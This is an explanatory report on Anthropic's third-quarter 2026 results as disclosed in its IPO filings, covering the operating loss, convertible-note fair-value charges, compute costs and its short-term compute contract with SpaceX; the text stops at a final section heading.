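# Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 operating loss and its spending on short-term compute

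## What did Anthropic report for the third quarter of 2026?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported an operating loss of $567 million for the three months to September 30, 2026, or roughly three cents for every dollar of revenue. Revenue was $16.956 billion, and operating expenses were about $17.5 billion. The company had made an operating profit in the previous quarter. It published the figures on November 2, 2026, in a revised version of the document it had filed to sell shares to the public.

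Anthropic attributes the loss "primarily" to two items, each several times the size of the loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing on both. The first is "$5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments". Anthropic pays more for this capacity than for capacity on multi-year contracts, and the $5.0 billion is the whole bill, not just the extra. The second is $2.0 billion of "non-cash charges" for matching employees' gifts to charity.

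### What Anthropic sells, and what it has to buy

Anthropic's customers mostly pay by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Developers whose software calls a Claude model pay a higher rate for the tokens it writes (output) than for the tokens it reads (input). According to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, the Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, someone who feeds in a report of 100,000 tokens and gets back a summary of 2,000 pays 44 cents. The amount is small, but an AI agent that reads through a company's code, edits it and runs tests can make many such calls on a single task.

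Usage of this kind brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue. Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. An individual pays $20 a month for the Pro plan, or $100 or $200 for the Max plans, which have larger allowances. Most of the money comes from businesses that spend heavily, despite the tens of millions of small accounts. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Together they supplied 74% of revenue in that period.

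Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's nine-month revenue, and each of the three keeps a fee. Amazon and Google also rent computing capacity to Anthropic and own large stakes in it. The way Amazon invested accounts for most of the net loss, as explained below.

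Anthropic's main purchase is compute, the computing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers, that it uses to train its models and run them for customers. It pays to train a model before the model earns any revenue, and the cost of running the model then rises with sales because every customer request uses compute. Compute and infrastructure expense was $9,863 million in the third quarter, or 56% of operating expenses and 58 cents per dollar of revenue (both calculations). Sacra warns against using this expense to work out a gross margin, because it covers more than serving customers' requests. The remaining operating expenses, about $7.7 billion, include salaries and the donation-matching charge.

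### The two filings

An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before it sells shares to the American public. It contains a draft prospectus, which describes the company's business and risks and includes its accounts. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a warning that nobody may buy the shares until the statement takes effect. The SEC reviews the document but does not vouch for it, and the cover also includes the standard notice that the SEC has not approved the shares or "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

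Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. It filed the public version on October 26, with accounts through June 30. Those accounts put first-half revenue at $16,286 million, the operating loss at $693 million and the net loss at $80,748 million. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) extended the accounts to September 30. Rijo explains that a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, and puts this one in the second group. Anthropic replaced the six-month statements with nine-month ones, added a third-quarter column to its quarterly tables and rewrote management's discussion of the results around it. The price range and number of shares were still blank.

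The third-quarter figures are unaudited, so they could still change at year-end. This is routine for quarterly results, since outside auditors normally give their opinion on the annual accounts.

The reported figures are at least consistent with one another. Subtracting the first-half operating loss of $693 million from the nine-month loss of $1,260 million leaves the third-quarter loss of $567 million. Press reports differed on this figure. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) gives an operating loss of $536 million, which does not fit the totals and looks like a slip.

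Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the initial public offering (IPO) had closed.

### Three measures of profit

Coverage of the quarter variously reports that Anthropic lost $567 million, lost $23.3 billion or made a profit of $2.5 billion. All three figures are correct, but they include different costs.

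Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, an operating margin of about minus 3%. Operating income or loss is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. US accounting rules govern what goes into it, so it is the most useful of the three measures for judging whether the company's sales cover its costs.

Adjusted operating income, Anthropic's own measure, excludes stock-based pay (shares and options given to employees) and the donation-matching charges. Deutscher reports it as $2.5 billion for the quarter. That is just under 15% of revenue, consistent with the 15% adjusted operating margin that Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

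The adjusted profit and the operating loss differ by about $3.1 billion, calculated from rounded figures. Donation matching accounts for $2.0 billion, and the remaining $1.1 billion or so is presumably almost all stock-based pay. The argument for excluding such items is that they use no cash and that a large one-off charge can hide how the business is doing. The argument against is strongest for stock-based pay, because employees accept shares in place of salary, and a company that stopped granting them would have to pay more in cash. Each new share also reduces the other shareholders' percentage stake. Companies choose their own adjustments, so Anthropic's 15% adjusted margin is not directly comparable with another company's.

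Short-term compute is not among the items that Anthropic leaves out. The $2.5 billion is what remained after the company had paid for it.

Net loss counts everything, including interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. For the third quarter it was $23,291 million.

### Why the net loss is about 40 times the operating loss

Anthropic lost $23,291 million in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $17 billion. Of that loss, $21,936 million came from changes in the fair value of convertible notes and similar financing instruments. Fair value is an estimate of what an instrument would sell for today. A reader who saw only the summary in AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), that the company "lost $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion", could reasonably but wrongly conclude that Anthropic had spent about $40 billion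 in three months.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100, and the note converts into ten shares worth $10 each. At the start, the company records a debt of $100. The business does well, and the shares rise to $18. The investor's claim is now worth $180, so a company that carries the note at fair value has to record a debt of $180. It records the $80 increase as an expense, which adds $80 to its net loss even though it hasn't paid any cash. If the shares fell back to $15 the next quarter, the recorded debt would drop to $150 and the company would book a gain of $30.

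The charge rises with Anthropic's valuation, so the company reports a larger net loss when investors think better of it.

Amazon holds Anthropic's convertible notes, through which it lent much of the money it has committed to the company since 2023. 董's *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the outstanding principal was $6.2 billion and was Anthropic's only debt. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Those terms were set when Anthropic was worth far less. Investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion at the end of May, and the recorded debt rose each time. On June 30, Amazon recorded the notes in its accounts at $97.9 billion,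 which works out to almost sixteen times the principal.

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of the year was larger still, at $104 billion, of which about $94 billion came from the same kind of charge. Most of those charges fell in the first half, when the valuation rose fastest.

| $ million | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16,286 | 16,956 | 33,242 |
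| Operating loss | 693 | 567 | 1,260 |
| Fair-value charges | 72,388* | 21,936 | 94,324 |
| Other items below the operating line | 7,667* | 788* | 8,455* |
| Net loss | 80,748 | 23,291 | 104,039 |

\* Calculated from the other figures in the table.

The row of other items is what remains of the gap between the operating loss and the net loss after the fair-value charges are taken out. Over nine months it comes to $8.5 billion, several times the operating loss. Sacra, whose profile gives most of these figures, does not itemize it. In the third quarter it is under $800 million, so it barely changes the explanation of the $23.3 billion.

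Cash flow helps show how much of the loss was money spent. In the nine months for which Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. At the end of September, the company had $95.6 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments.

The charge reflects a real cost to Anthropic's other shareholders. Anthropic borrowed $6.2 billion and in return promised shares that are now worth many times as much, so the other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company once Amazon has converted everything. The charge measures how expensive that early money turned out to be, not whether selling access to Claude covers the cost of providing it.

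The number also depends a good deal on judgment. An unlisted company has no daily share price, so the company and its shareholders have to estimate what its shares are worth. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' most recent valuations of the same notes before the offering. Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion. The difference of $15.7 billion is about 28 times Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter (a calculation). If Anthropic had used Amazon's estimate, its net loss would have been larger by roughly that amount, with no change in its business.

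### What happened to the notes at the IPO

Most of Amazon's convertible notes remained on Anthropic's accounts as debt after the IPO, although such notes usually convert into shares at that point. The terms let Amazon convert only while its stake in Anthropic stays within 12%, and Lichtenberg, citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon chose not to waive that cap for the offering.

If converted in full, the notes would become 1,840 million shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. Cape Fear Advisors found in the prospectus that Anthropic issued 293 million of those shares at the offering, or 16% of the total by this report's calculation. Holders keep their claim on the remaining 1,548 million through "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter as room opens under the cap. Anthropic repays in cash any notes that have not converted by maturity.

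Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's shares after the offering, because it also held preferred stock that converted at the same time. This percentage can exceed the cap without breaking it because it counts only existing shares, while the cap, as 董 describes it, applies to a partly diluted count that also includes some shares Anthropic has yet to issue. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6%.

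Since the listing, Anthropic's shares have had a public price, so the company no longer has to estimate their value. At the offering price of $83, Amazon's whole claim was worth about $152.8 billion, $22.3 billion more than Anthropic had last recorded. Unless the shares end December well below $83, Anthropic will record another fair-value charge in the fourth quarter. At $83, that charge would be about as large as the third quarter's.

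After that, the size of the charge depends on Anthropic's share price, which is $83. With 1,548 million shares still to come from the rollover notes, each dollar the price rises over a quarter adds about $1.5 billion to the net loss, and each dollar it falls reduces the loss by the same amount. That is nearly three times the operating loss Anthropic reported for the third quarter. This calculation assumes that the value of the notes follows the share price one for one.

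## How does the quarter compare with the ones before it?

Anthropic took in more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year, but it went from an operating profit to an operating loss. Operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion from the second quarter, while revenue rose by only $5.4 billion.

Anthropic had an operating loss in six of the last seven quarters, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The only profitable quarter was the second quarter of 2026. The third quarter's $567 million loss is the smallest of the six.

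| $ million | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per $1 of revenue | Total operating expenses | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 376 | 940* | $2.51 | | |
| Q2 2025 | 787* | 1,390* | $1.77* | | |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 2,050* | $1.48* | | |
| Q4 2025 | 2,050* | 3,000* | $1.45* | | |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731* | 3,390* | $0.72* | 6,398* | −1,667* |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 5,560* | $0.48 | 10,581* | +974 |
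| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 9,863 | $0.58 | 17,523* | −567 |

\* Starred figures are calculated from published totals, ratios and growth rates. Changes between quarters in the text below are calculated from this table unless a source is cited. Figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 could be off by about $100 million.

The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. The half-year compute total of $8.945 billion comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Two of the 2025 compute figures are calculated from growth rates. Compute and infrastructure spending rose 382% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so dividing $9,863 million by 4.82 gives about $2,050 million for the third quarter of 2025. The same calculation gives the figure for the second quarter of 2025, using the 300% rise that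 Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on the S-1. The figures for the last quarter of 2025 are the least certain. Revenue is the year's $4.6 billion minus the first three quarters, and compute expense is calculated from that revenue and a ratio of the two that Anthropic publishes. The four compute figures for 2025 add up to $7.4 billion, close to the $7.3 billion for the year in TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026).

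### Compute as a share of revenue

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar its customers paid. It was a small business then, with revenue of $386 million in all of 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents on compute for every dollar customers paid.

Anthropic publishes the inverse of this ratio, revenue divided by compute expense, which it calls "compute efficiency". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives it as 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that it then fell to 1.72 in the third quarter.

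Compute spending per dollar of revenue fell unevenly. Through 2025, compute spending grew by a fairly steady 46% or 47% a quarter. Revenue grew faster in the second and third quarters, by 109% and 76%, which brought compute spending down to $1.48 per dollar of revenue. In the fourth quarter revenue grew by only about 48%, so the ratio hardly changed.

In the first quarter of 2026, revenue more than doubled, while compute spending rose by between 10% and 20%, the smallest increase in the series. Compute spending per dollar of revenue halved, to 72 cents (Quartz reported 71 cents in May 2026). Compute spending then rose 64% in the second quarter and 77% in the third, the largest increase in the series. Some of that growth may have been catching up, since a company whose sales double while its computing capacity grows by about a sixth will probably soon be short of capacity.

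The third quarter's ratio, 58 cents, was worse than the second quarter's but better than any other quarter's. Over a year, revenue rose about twelvefold while compute spending rose almost fivefold, but from the second quarter to the third, compute spending grew much faster than revenue.

While compute cost more than Anthropic's revenue, compute alone was enough to cause an operating loss. Parekh puts the operating loss for the first half of 2025 at $2.1 billion. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts it at more than $8 billion for the whole year, which leaves about $6 billion for the second half. Compute contributed to the larger loss, but so did other operating expenses, which rose from roughly $0.9 billion in the first half to more than $4 billion in the second (both figures are calculations).

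### How Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter

Between the first and second quarters of 2026, revenue rose by $6.8 billion, or 144%, while operating expenses rose by $4.2 billion, including about $2.2 billion for compute. Anthropic therefore went from an operating loss of $1,667 million to an operating profit of $974 million, or 8 cents per dollar of revenue. The profit was well above the May projection of $559 million reported in Reuters' *Anthropic nears first quarterly profit, agrees to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion monthly* (2026).

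Revenue can grow this much faster than compute because most of the compute does not serve customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports from the S-1 that most of the first-half compute bill went to research and development, which includes training new models, and less than a third went to answering customers' requests. Calculated from those figures, serving customers took less than 19 cents of each dollar they paid.

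Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company spends $70 on compute for research, plus 18 cents on compute to serve customers for each dollar of sales. With sales of $100, its compute costs $88, or 88 cents per dollar of sales. If sales rise to $250 and the research budget stays the same, compute costs $115, or 46 cents per dollar. The ratio falls because the research cost is spread over more sales, even though serving customers still costs 18 cents per dollar.

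Compute can also take a larger share of revenue in a quarter even if customers are just as profitable to serve as before, because the research budget depends on what Anthropic decides to train.

Parekh attributes the sales to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude Cowork, its agent for other office work. Much of the growth appears to have come from companies that were already buying. Rijo reports net revenue retention of approximately 900% at the end of September, which on the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. According to Tully, the number of customers that had each brought in more than $100,000 over a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 now. Rijo reports that about 250 of those current customers had passed $10 million.

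### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Anthropic added $5.4 billion in revenue, less than the $6.8 billion it added in the second quarter. Growth would have slowed to 59% even if it had added $6.8 billion again, because the same dollar increase is a smaller percentage of a larger business.

Revenue growth of 47% in three months is extremely fast by most standards, and would more than quadruple a company's revenue if it continued for a year. Anthropic's revenue grew at about the same rate in the last quarter of 2025, just before its two fastest quarters, so one slower quarter is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

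Only one of the possible causes has a published figure. Anthropic says lower prices on new versions of its models and contractual discounts reduced the increase in revenue between the two quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have risen by $6.0 billion, or 52%, which is still about $0.8 billion less than the second quarter's increase. Lower prices and discounts therefore explain less than half of the shortfall.

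Even that probably overstates what the price cuts cost Anthropic. Suppose a new model costs $20 per million tokens where the old one cost $25. A customer who keeps buying 10 million tokens pays $200 instead of $250, so Anthropic takes in $50 less. If the lower price leads the customer to buy 15 million tokens, Anthropic takes in $300, which is more than before. A breakdown of revenue into price and usage would still show a reduction from price. The $600 million comes from this kind of breakdown, and it does not show what customers would have bought at the old prices.

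Nolan thinks the reductions may reflect pressure from competitors that are cutting their own prices. Deutscher also points to competition from OpenAI, Google and open-source models, and notes that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. But Google launched that model in late October, so it cannot have affected sales in the quarter.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, mostly blames Anthropic's models, arguing that they were weak for a time relative to the competition. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, customers worried about data retention with Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. This is an informed observer's judgment, and no published figure shows how many sales Anthropic lost for any of these reasons. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

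Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons, presumably summer holidays. The 2025 figures give this little support, because growth was faster in the third quarter (76%) than in the fourth (about 48%). But one year of data, from when Anthropic was much smaller, can't rule out a seasonal effect.

In its prospectus, quoted by MarketWatch, Anthropic had warned investors to expect slower growth: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates." Fast-growing companies routinely include such warnings, and this one does not explain what happened between July and September.

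Growth also faces a risk that may not have shown up in the quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) links to a report that customers Anthropic had flagged accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue, and that tighter enforcement may affect sales. At third-quarter revenue, that share would be worth $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter (a calculation), more than the price reductions.

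### Costs rose faster than sales

Revenue grew by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, but expenses grew by $6.9 billion. The difference of about $1.5 billion accounts for the whole swing from profit to loss. Slower revenue growth alone would not have produced a loss, because profit would still have risen if expenses had grown by less than $5.4 billion.

Compute and infrastructure made up $4.3 billion of the increase, nearly twice as much as they added in the second quarter. Dina reports that Anthropic's personnel spending fell to $1,711 million from $1,857 million in the second quarter, though it was still more than three times the $489 million of a year earlier. A company spreads the cost of an employee's share options over the period in which the employee earns them, and that period had ended for some of Anthropic's awards, so the drop does not mean that Anthropic cut its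 workforce.

Everything else rose by about $2.8 billion. This group includes the $2.0 billion donation-matching charge, which is too large to be part of the personnel figure.

The third quarter looks better when measured by cash flow, because the donation-matching charge and stock-based pay don't use cash. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half and $6.6 billion over the first nine months, so they generated about $2.7 billion in the third quarter. The first-half average was just under $2 billion a quarter.

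Adjusted operating income grew by about $300 million, to $2,463 million. Revenue grew much faster, so the adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan attributes the fall largely to the higher price of short-term compute. The donation-matching charge did not contribute to it, because the adjusted figures exclude that charge.

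## What is short-term compute, and why did Anthropic buy $5 billion of it?

Short-term compute is computing capacity that Anthropic rents on short commitments when its multi-year contracts don't supply enough. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to just over half of its compute bill. It needed the extra capacity because its business grew about fivefold in five months, and data centers take much longer to build. Most of the money almost certainly went to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which had spare capacity in its AI data centers.

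### How AI companies get compute

The simplest way to get compute is to rent it by the hour. A cloud provider, which owns data centers and rents out the machines in them, posts an hourly price, and the customer pays until it switches the machine off. The provider then has to find another customer or leave the machine idle, so its price has to cover the idle hours too. The customer risks finding no machines free when it needs one.

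Suppose a machine costs its owner $100 a day whether or not anyone uses it. If one customer pays for all 365 days of the year, the owner breaks even at $100 a day. If the owner expects to find customers for only 250 days, it has to charge $146 a day to break even.

A contract for several months falls in between. The owner knows what the machine will earn until the contract ends, but then has to find a new customer, and by then newer chips may have made the machine less attractive.

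A multi-year reservation moves most of the risk to the buyer, which promises to pay for years, often even for capacity it doesn't use. The owner can therefore accept a lower price and borrow more easily. The research group Epoch AI explains that a long lease commits the buyer to a known series of payments, which encourages outside investors to pay for the equipment and buildings up front. Investors still have to judge whether the buyer will be able to pay, and they want a higher return from a company with a short history.

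Anthropic has signed several contracts of this kind. The investment firm InterCapital puts Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Amazon at more than $100 billion over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Data centers are usually measured by the electrical power they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In Anthropic's announcement, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the agreement as a commitment to use Amazon's Trainium chips "for the next decade". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic owes much of what it has promised its cloud providers regardless of how much its customers use Claude. Many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

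A company can also buy chips, or lease them for most of their useful life, and install them in its own data center or a partner's. It pays for the chips even when they are idle and bears the loss if they go out of date early, but it avoids paying a cloud provider's profit margin. Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan for dedicated infrastructure, takes this approach with five-year leases.

Short-term prices can fall below long-term ones when there is a glut, because an owner with idle machines would rather rent them out cheaply for a month than earn nothing. In a shortage, a buyer that needs machines next month has few sellers to choose from, so it pays extra for scarcity as well as for the owner's idle time.

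### What Anthropic says about it

Anthropic described the extra cost of short-term compute more strongly in its November filing than in its October one. In October it said that short-term compute "typically carries a higher cost per unit", but by November it said that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026).

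The change may mean that scarcity had widened the gap, or only that Anthropic now had a loss to explain. The word "currently" suggests that Anthropic expects the gap to narrow. Neither phrase includes a percentage, so the share of the loss due to the higher price has to be estimated.

In the passages that analysts have quoted, Anthropic defines short-term compute as capacity that it buys "during periods of high demand" and plans to replace as Anthropic Direct comes online. Those passages do not include a maximum length for a short-term commitment. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic does not name the supplier.

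Anthropic probably bought short-term compute in the second quarter too. Its compute bill was $5.6 billion that quarter, while its third-quarter bill would have been about $4.9 billion without the $5.0 billion of short-term compute. Anthropic was adding long-term capacity over this period, so its spending on that capacity is unlikely to have fallen. If it didn't fall, subtracting $4.9 billion from the second-quarter bill leaves at least about $0.7 billion of short-term compute.

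### Why Anthropic ran short

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, its latest revenue multiplied out to a full year, was $9 billion at the end of 2025. According to InterCapital, it reached $30 billion early in the second quarter and $47 billion by late May. To have enough capacity by then, Anthropic would have had to plan for fivefold growth well before it happened. Instead, its compute spending fell far behind its revenue growth in the first quarter.

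Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the first quarter's growth as "80-fold". InterCapital interprets this as growth within the quarter, while Ojha, in *Anthropic’s Compute Speedrun*, interprets it as growth in usage over a year. The figure may well have been the quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Anthropic's run-rate revenue roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and April, and a business that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.

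The shortage affected customers. Anthropic limits how much each subscriber can use Claude within a five-hour window, and in the spring it lowered the limits for Claude Code at busy times of day. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes "aggressive rate caps" and a shift toward charging by usage, both because Anthropic was struggling to meet developers' needs. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that growth in consumer usage had affected reliability and performance, especially at peak hours, according to the technology news site TechInformed.

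The long-term contracts Anthropic signed that spring could not solve the problem quickly. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic on April 10, but the capacity was due to arrive in phases later in the year. A larger agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, for about 3.5 gigawatts, does not start until 2027.

On May 6, Anthropic announced a partnership with SpaceX, which already had machines running. Anthropic said the partnership would "substantially increase our capacity in the near term". The same day, it doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code and ended the peak-hour reductions for Pro and Max subscribers.

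Other companies were looking for capacity too. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the market for compute "intensely competitive", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It also warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic but compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google rents capacity from SpaceX for about $920 million a month. Google designs its own AI chips and runs one of the world's largest clouds, so its decision to rent is good evidence of a shortage.

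The new capacity did not end the limits. Patience reports a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. The survey counted plan allowances as well as capacity caps. A company may set allowances to get customers to buy a larger plan, so not all of the 62% reflects a lack of machines.

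### How much of the compute was for customers?

Customer demand is only part of the explanation, since most of the compute goes to research. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier. That is 27% of the half-year's $8.9 billion compute bill, which leaves about $6.5 billion for research and other uses (the percentage and the remainder are calculated). Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research compute, but this is more than the entire compute bill, so it is either a mistake or includes other costs.

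From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, compute spending rose by about $6.6 billion. Serving customers accounted for about a fifth of the increase (calculated from Kahn's figures and the quarterly totals above). Most of the rest presumably went to training and testing new models.

Some of the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter probably supported research or free use. In the first half, serving customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, it would have cost about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or half of the short-term spending. All of the short-term compute could have gone to paying customers only if it cost twice as much as Anthropic's other compute.

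The support may have been indirect: if rented machines take over customers' requests, Anthropic can use its other machines to train models. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud providers. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* says that the SpaceX capacity would go mainly toward answering subscribers' requests. Even if all of that capacity did, Anthropic could still have run less research and rented less from SpaceX.

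Paying a high price for compute to serve customers is easy to justify. At 15 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, Anthropic could pay double for the machines and still have 70 cents left for its other costs. Turning customers away would bring in no revenue and might send them to a competitor. Buying expensive compute for research is riskier, because the new model may disappoint.

### The SpaceX contract

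SpaceX started selling compute after it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. Its data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, are called Colossus. In spring 2026 SpaceX was moving its own training work from the first Colossus data center to the newer Colossus 2, and it told investors that renting to Anthropic was a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity".

SpaceX first published the terms in its IPO filing on May 20 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the three-year total in its headline. But either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so neither could count on anything close to that total.

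SpaceX's final prospectus, on June 12, added that neither side could give notice during the first three months (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Three months plus the 90 days' notice is about 180 days, which matches Musk's description of the deal in late May as a 180-day lease.

Musk also wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." Normally the seller wants a long contract, because it has to find a new customer when a short one ends. But SpaceX told SEC staff that if Anthropic left, SpaceX could easily rent the machines to others "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", or use them for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to play down the risk, since it was arguing that it did not depend on the Anthropic contracts and so did not have to publish them. Still, if it believed what it told the SEC, it had little need to charge Anthropic for the risk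 of idle machines, and any premium in the price would come mostly from scarcity.

The exit clause also puts Anthropic at risk, because the company could have only 90 days to replace machines it depends on to serve its subscribers.

Under the June terms, the capacity cost $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX described it as about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, so the price works out to roughly $3,850 a month per GPU, or $5.27 an hour around the clock. If Anthropic kept the chips busy only 70% of the time, each hour of actual use cost $7.53. These figures average several generations of chip, from the older H100 to the much faster GB200, so they can't be compared directly with the rental price of any one model. They also include the building, power and networking.

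The two companies expanded the arrangement several times between May and October. Anthropic's S-1 gives the later terms:

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Most Anthropic could pay in total | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion* | $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
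| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |
| Contract ends | May 2029 | During 2029 |

\* Calculated by Cape Fear Advisors from the monthly fee.

The monthly payment rises to about two and a half times the June level. Anthropic is also getting more capacity, so the price per chip may not be higher. Both sides gave up the right to leave the agreement in 2026, in exchange for the extra capacity or for more security.

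### Is SpaceX the short-term supplier?

Three months at the June rate would cost $3.75 billion, $1.25 billion less than Anthropic's short-term compute bill. But SpaceX reported that a single buyer of computing power, "Customer B", supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue of $14,575 million, or about $5.03 billion. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic, citing one unnamed person. Anthropic declined to comment.

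The published figures support that report. If Anthropic was paying the full monthly fee by July, as SpaceX's prospectus said it would, it would have supplied at least $3.75 billion, or 26% of SpaceX's revenue. According to 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*, only two customers supplied more than 10%, and the one that isn't Customer B supplied 16.6%, or $2.4 billion. Anthropic would therefore have to be Customer B.

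It is unclear whether Anthropic counts these payments as short-term compute. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the payments and the short-term compute spending are both about $5.0 billion, but that neither company's filing connects them. The payments may not count, because the agreements run into 2029 and Anthropic includes them in its long-term spending commitments.

The SpaceX payments and the short-term compute add up to $10.03 billion, which is more than Anthropic's whole $9.86 billion compute bill, even without counting any payments to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The two amounts must therefore overlap. If Anthropic's long-term contracts with other suppliers cost at least $3 billion, which is roughly the least it spent outside SpaceX in the second quarter, then at least $3.2 billion of the SpaceX payments were for short-term compute. This calculation assumes that both companies recorded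 the payments in the same quarter and that Anthropic recorded all of them as compute and infrastructure.

The simplest explanation is that the SpaceX payments and the $5.0 billion are the same money. Anthropic could reasonably call the agreements short-term because the period it cannot cancel is short. If October and November cost as much per month as the third quarter did, Anthropic will owe SpaceX an estimated $16 billion to $22 billion from October until the earliest exit dates, depending on how the payments divide between the two agreements. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum. Anthropic may instead count only some of the SpaceX capacity as short-term and have rented the rest of its short-term compute elsewhere.

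Payments to SpaceX also account for much of the jump in compute spending from the second quarter. Anthropic paid SpaceX a reduced fee in May and June, so its second-quarter bill was less than the $2.5 billion that two full months at the June rate would have cost. The bill therefore rose by more than $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or nearly 60% of the $4.3 billion increase in all compute spending.

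## How much of the operating loss comes from short-term compute?

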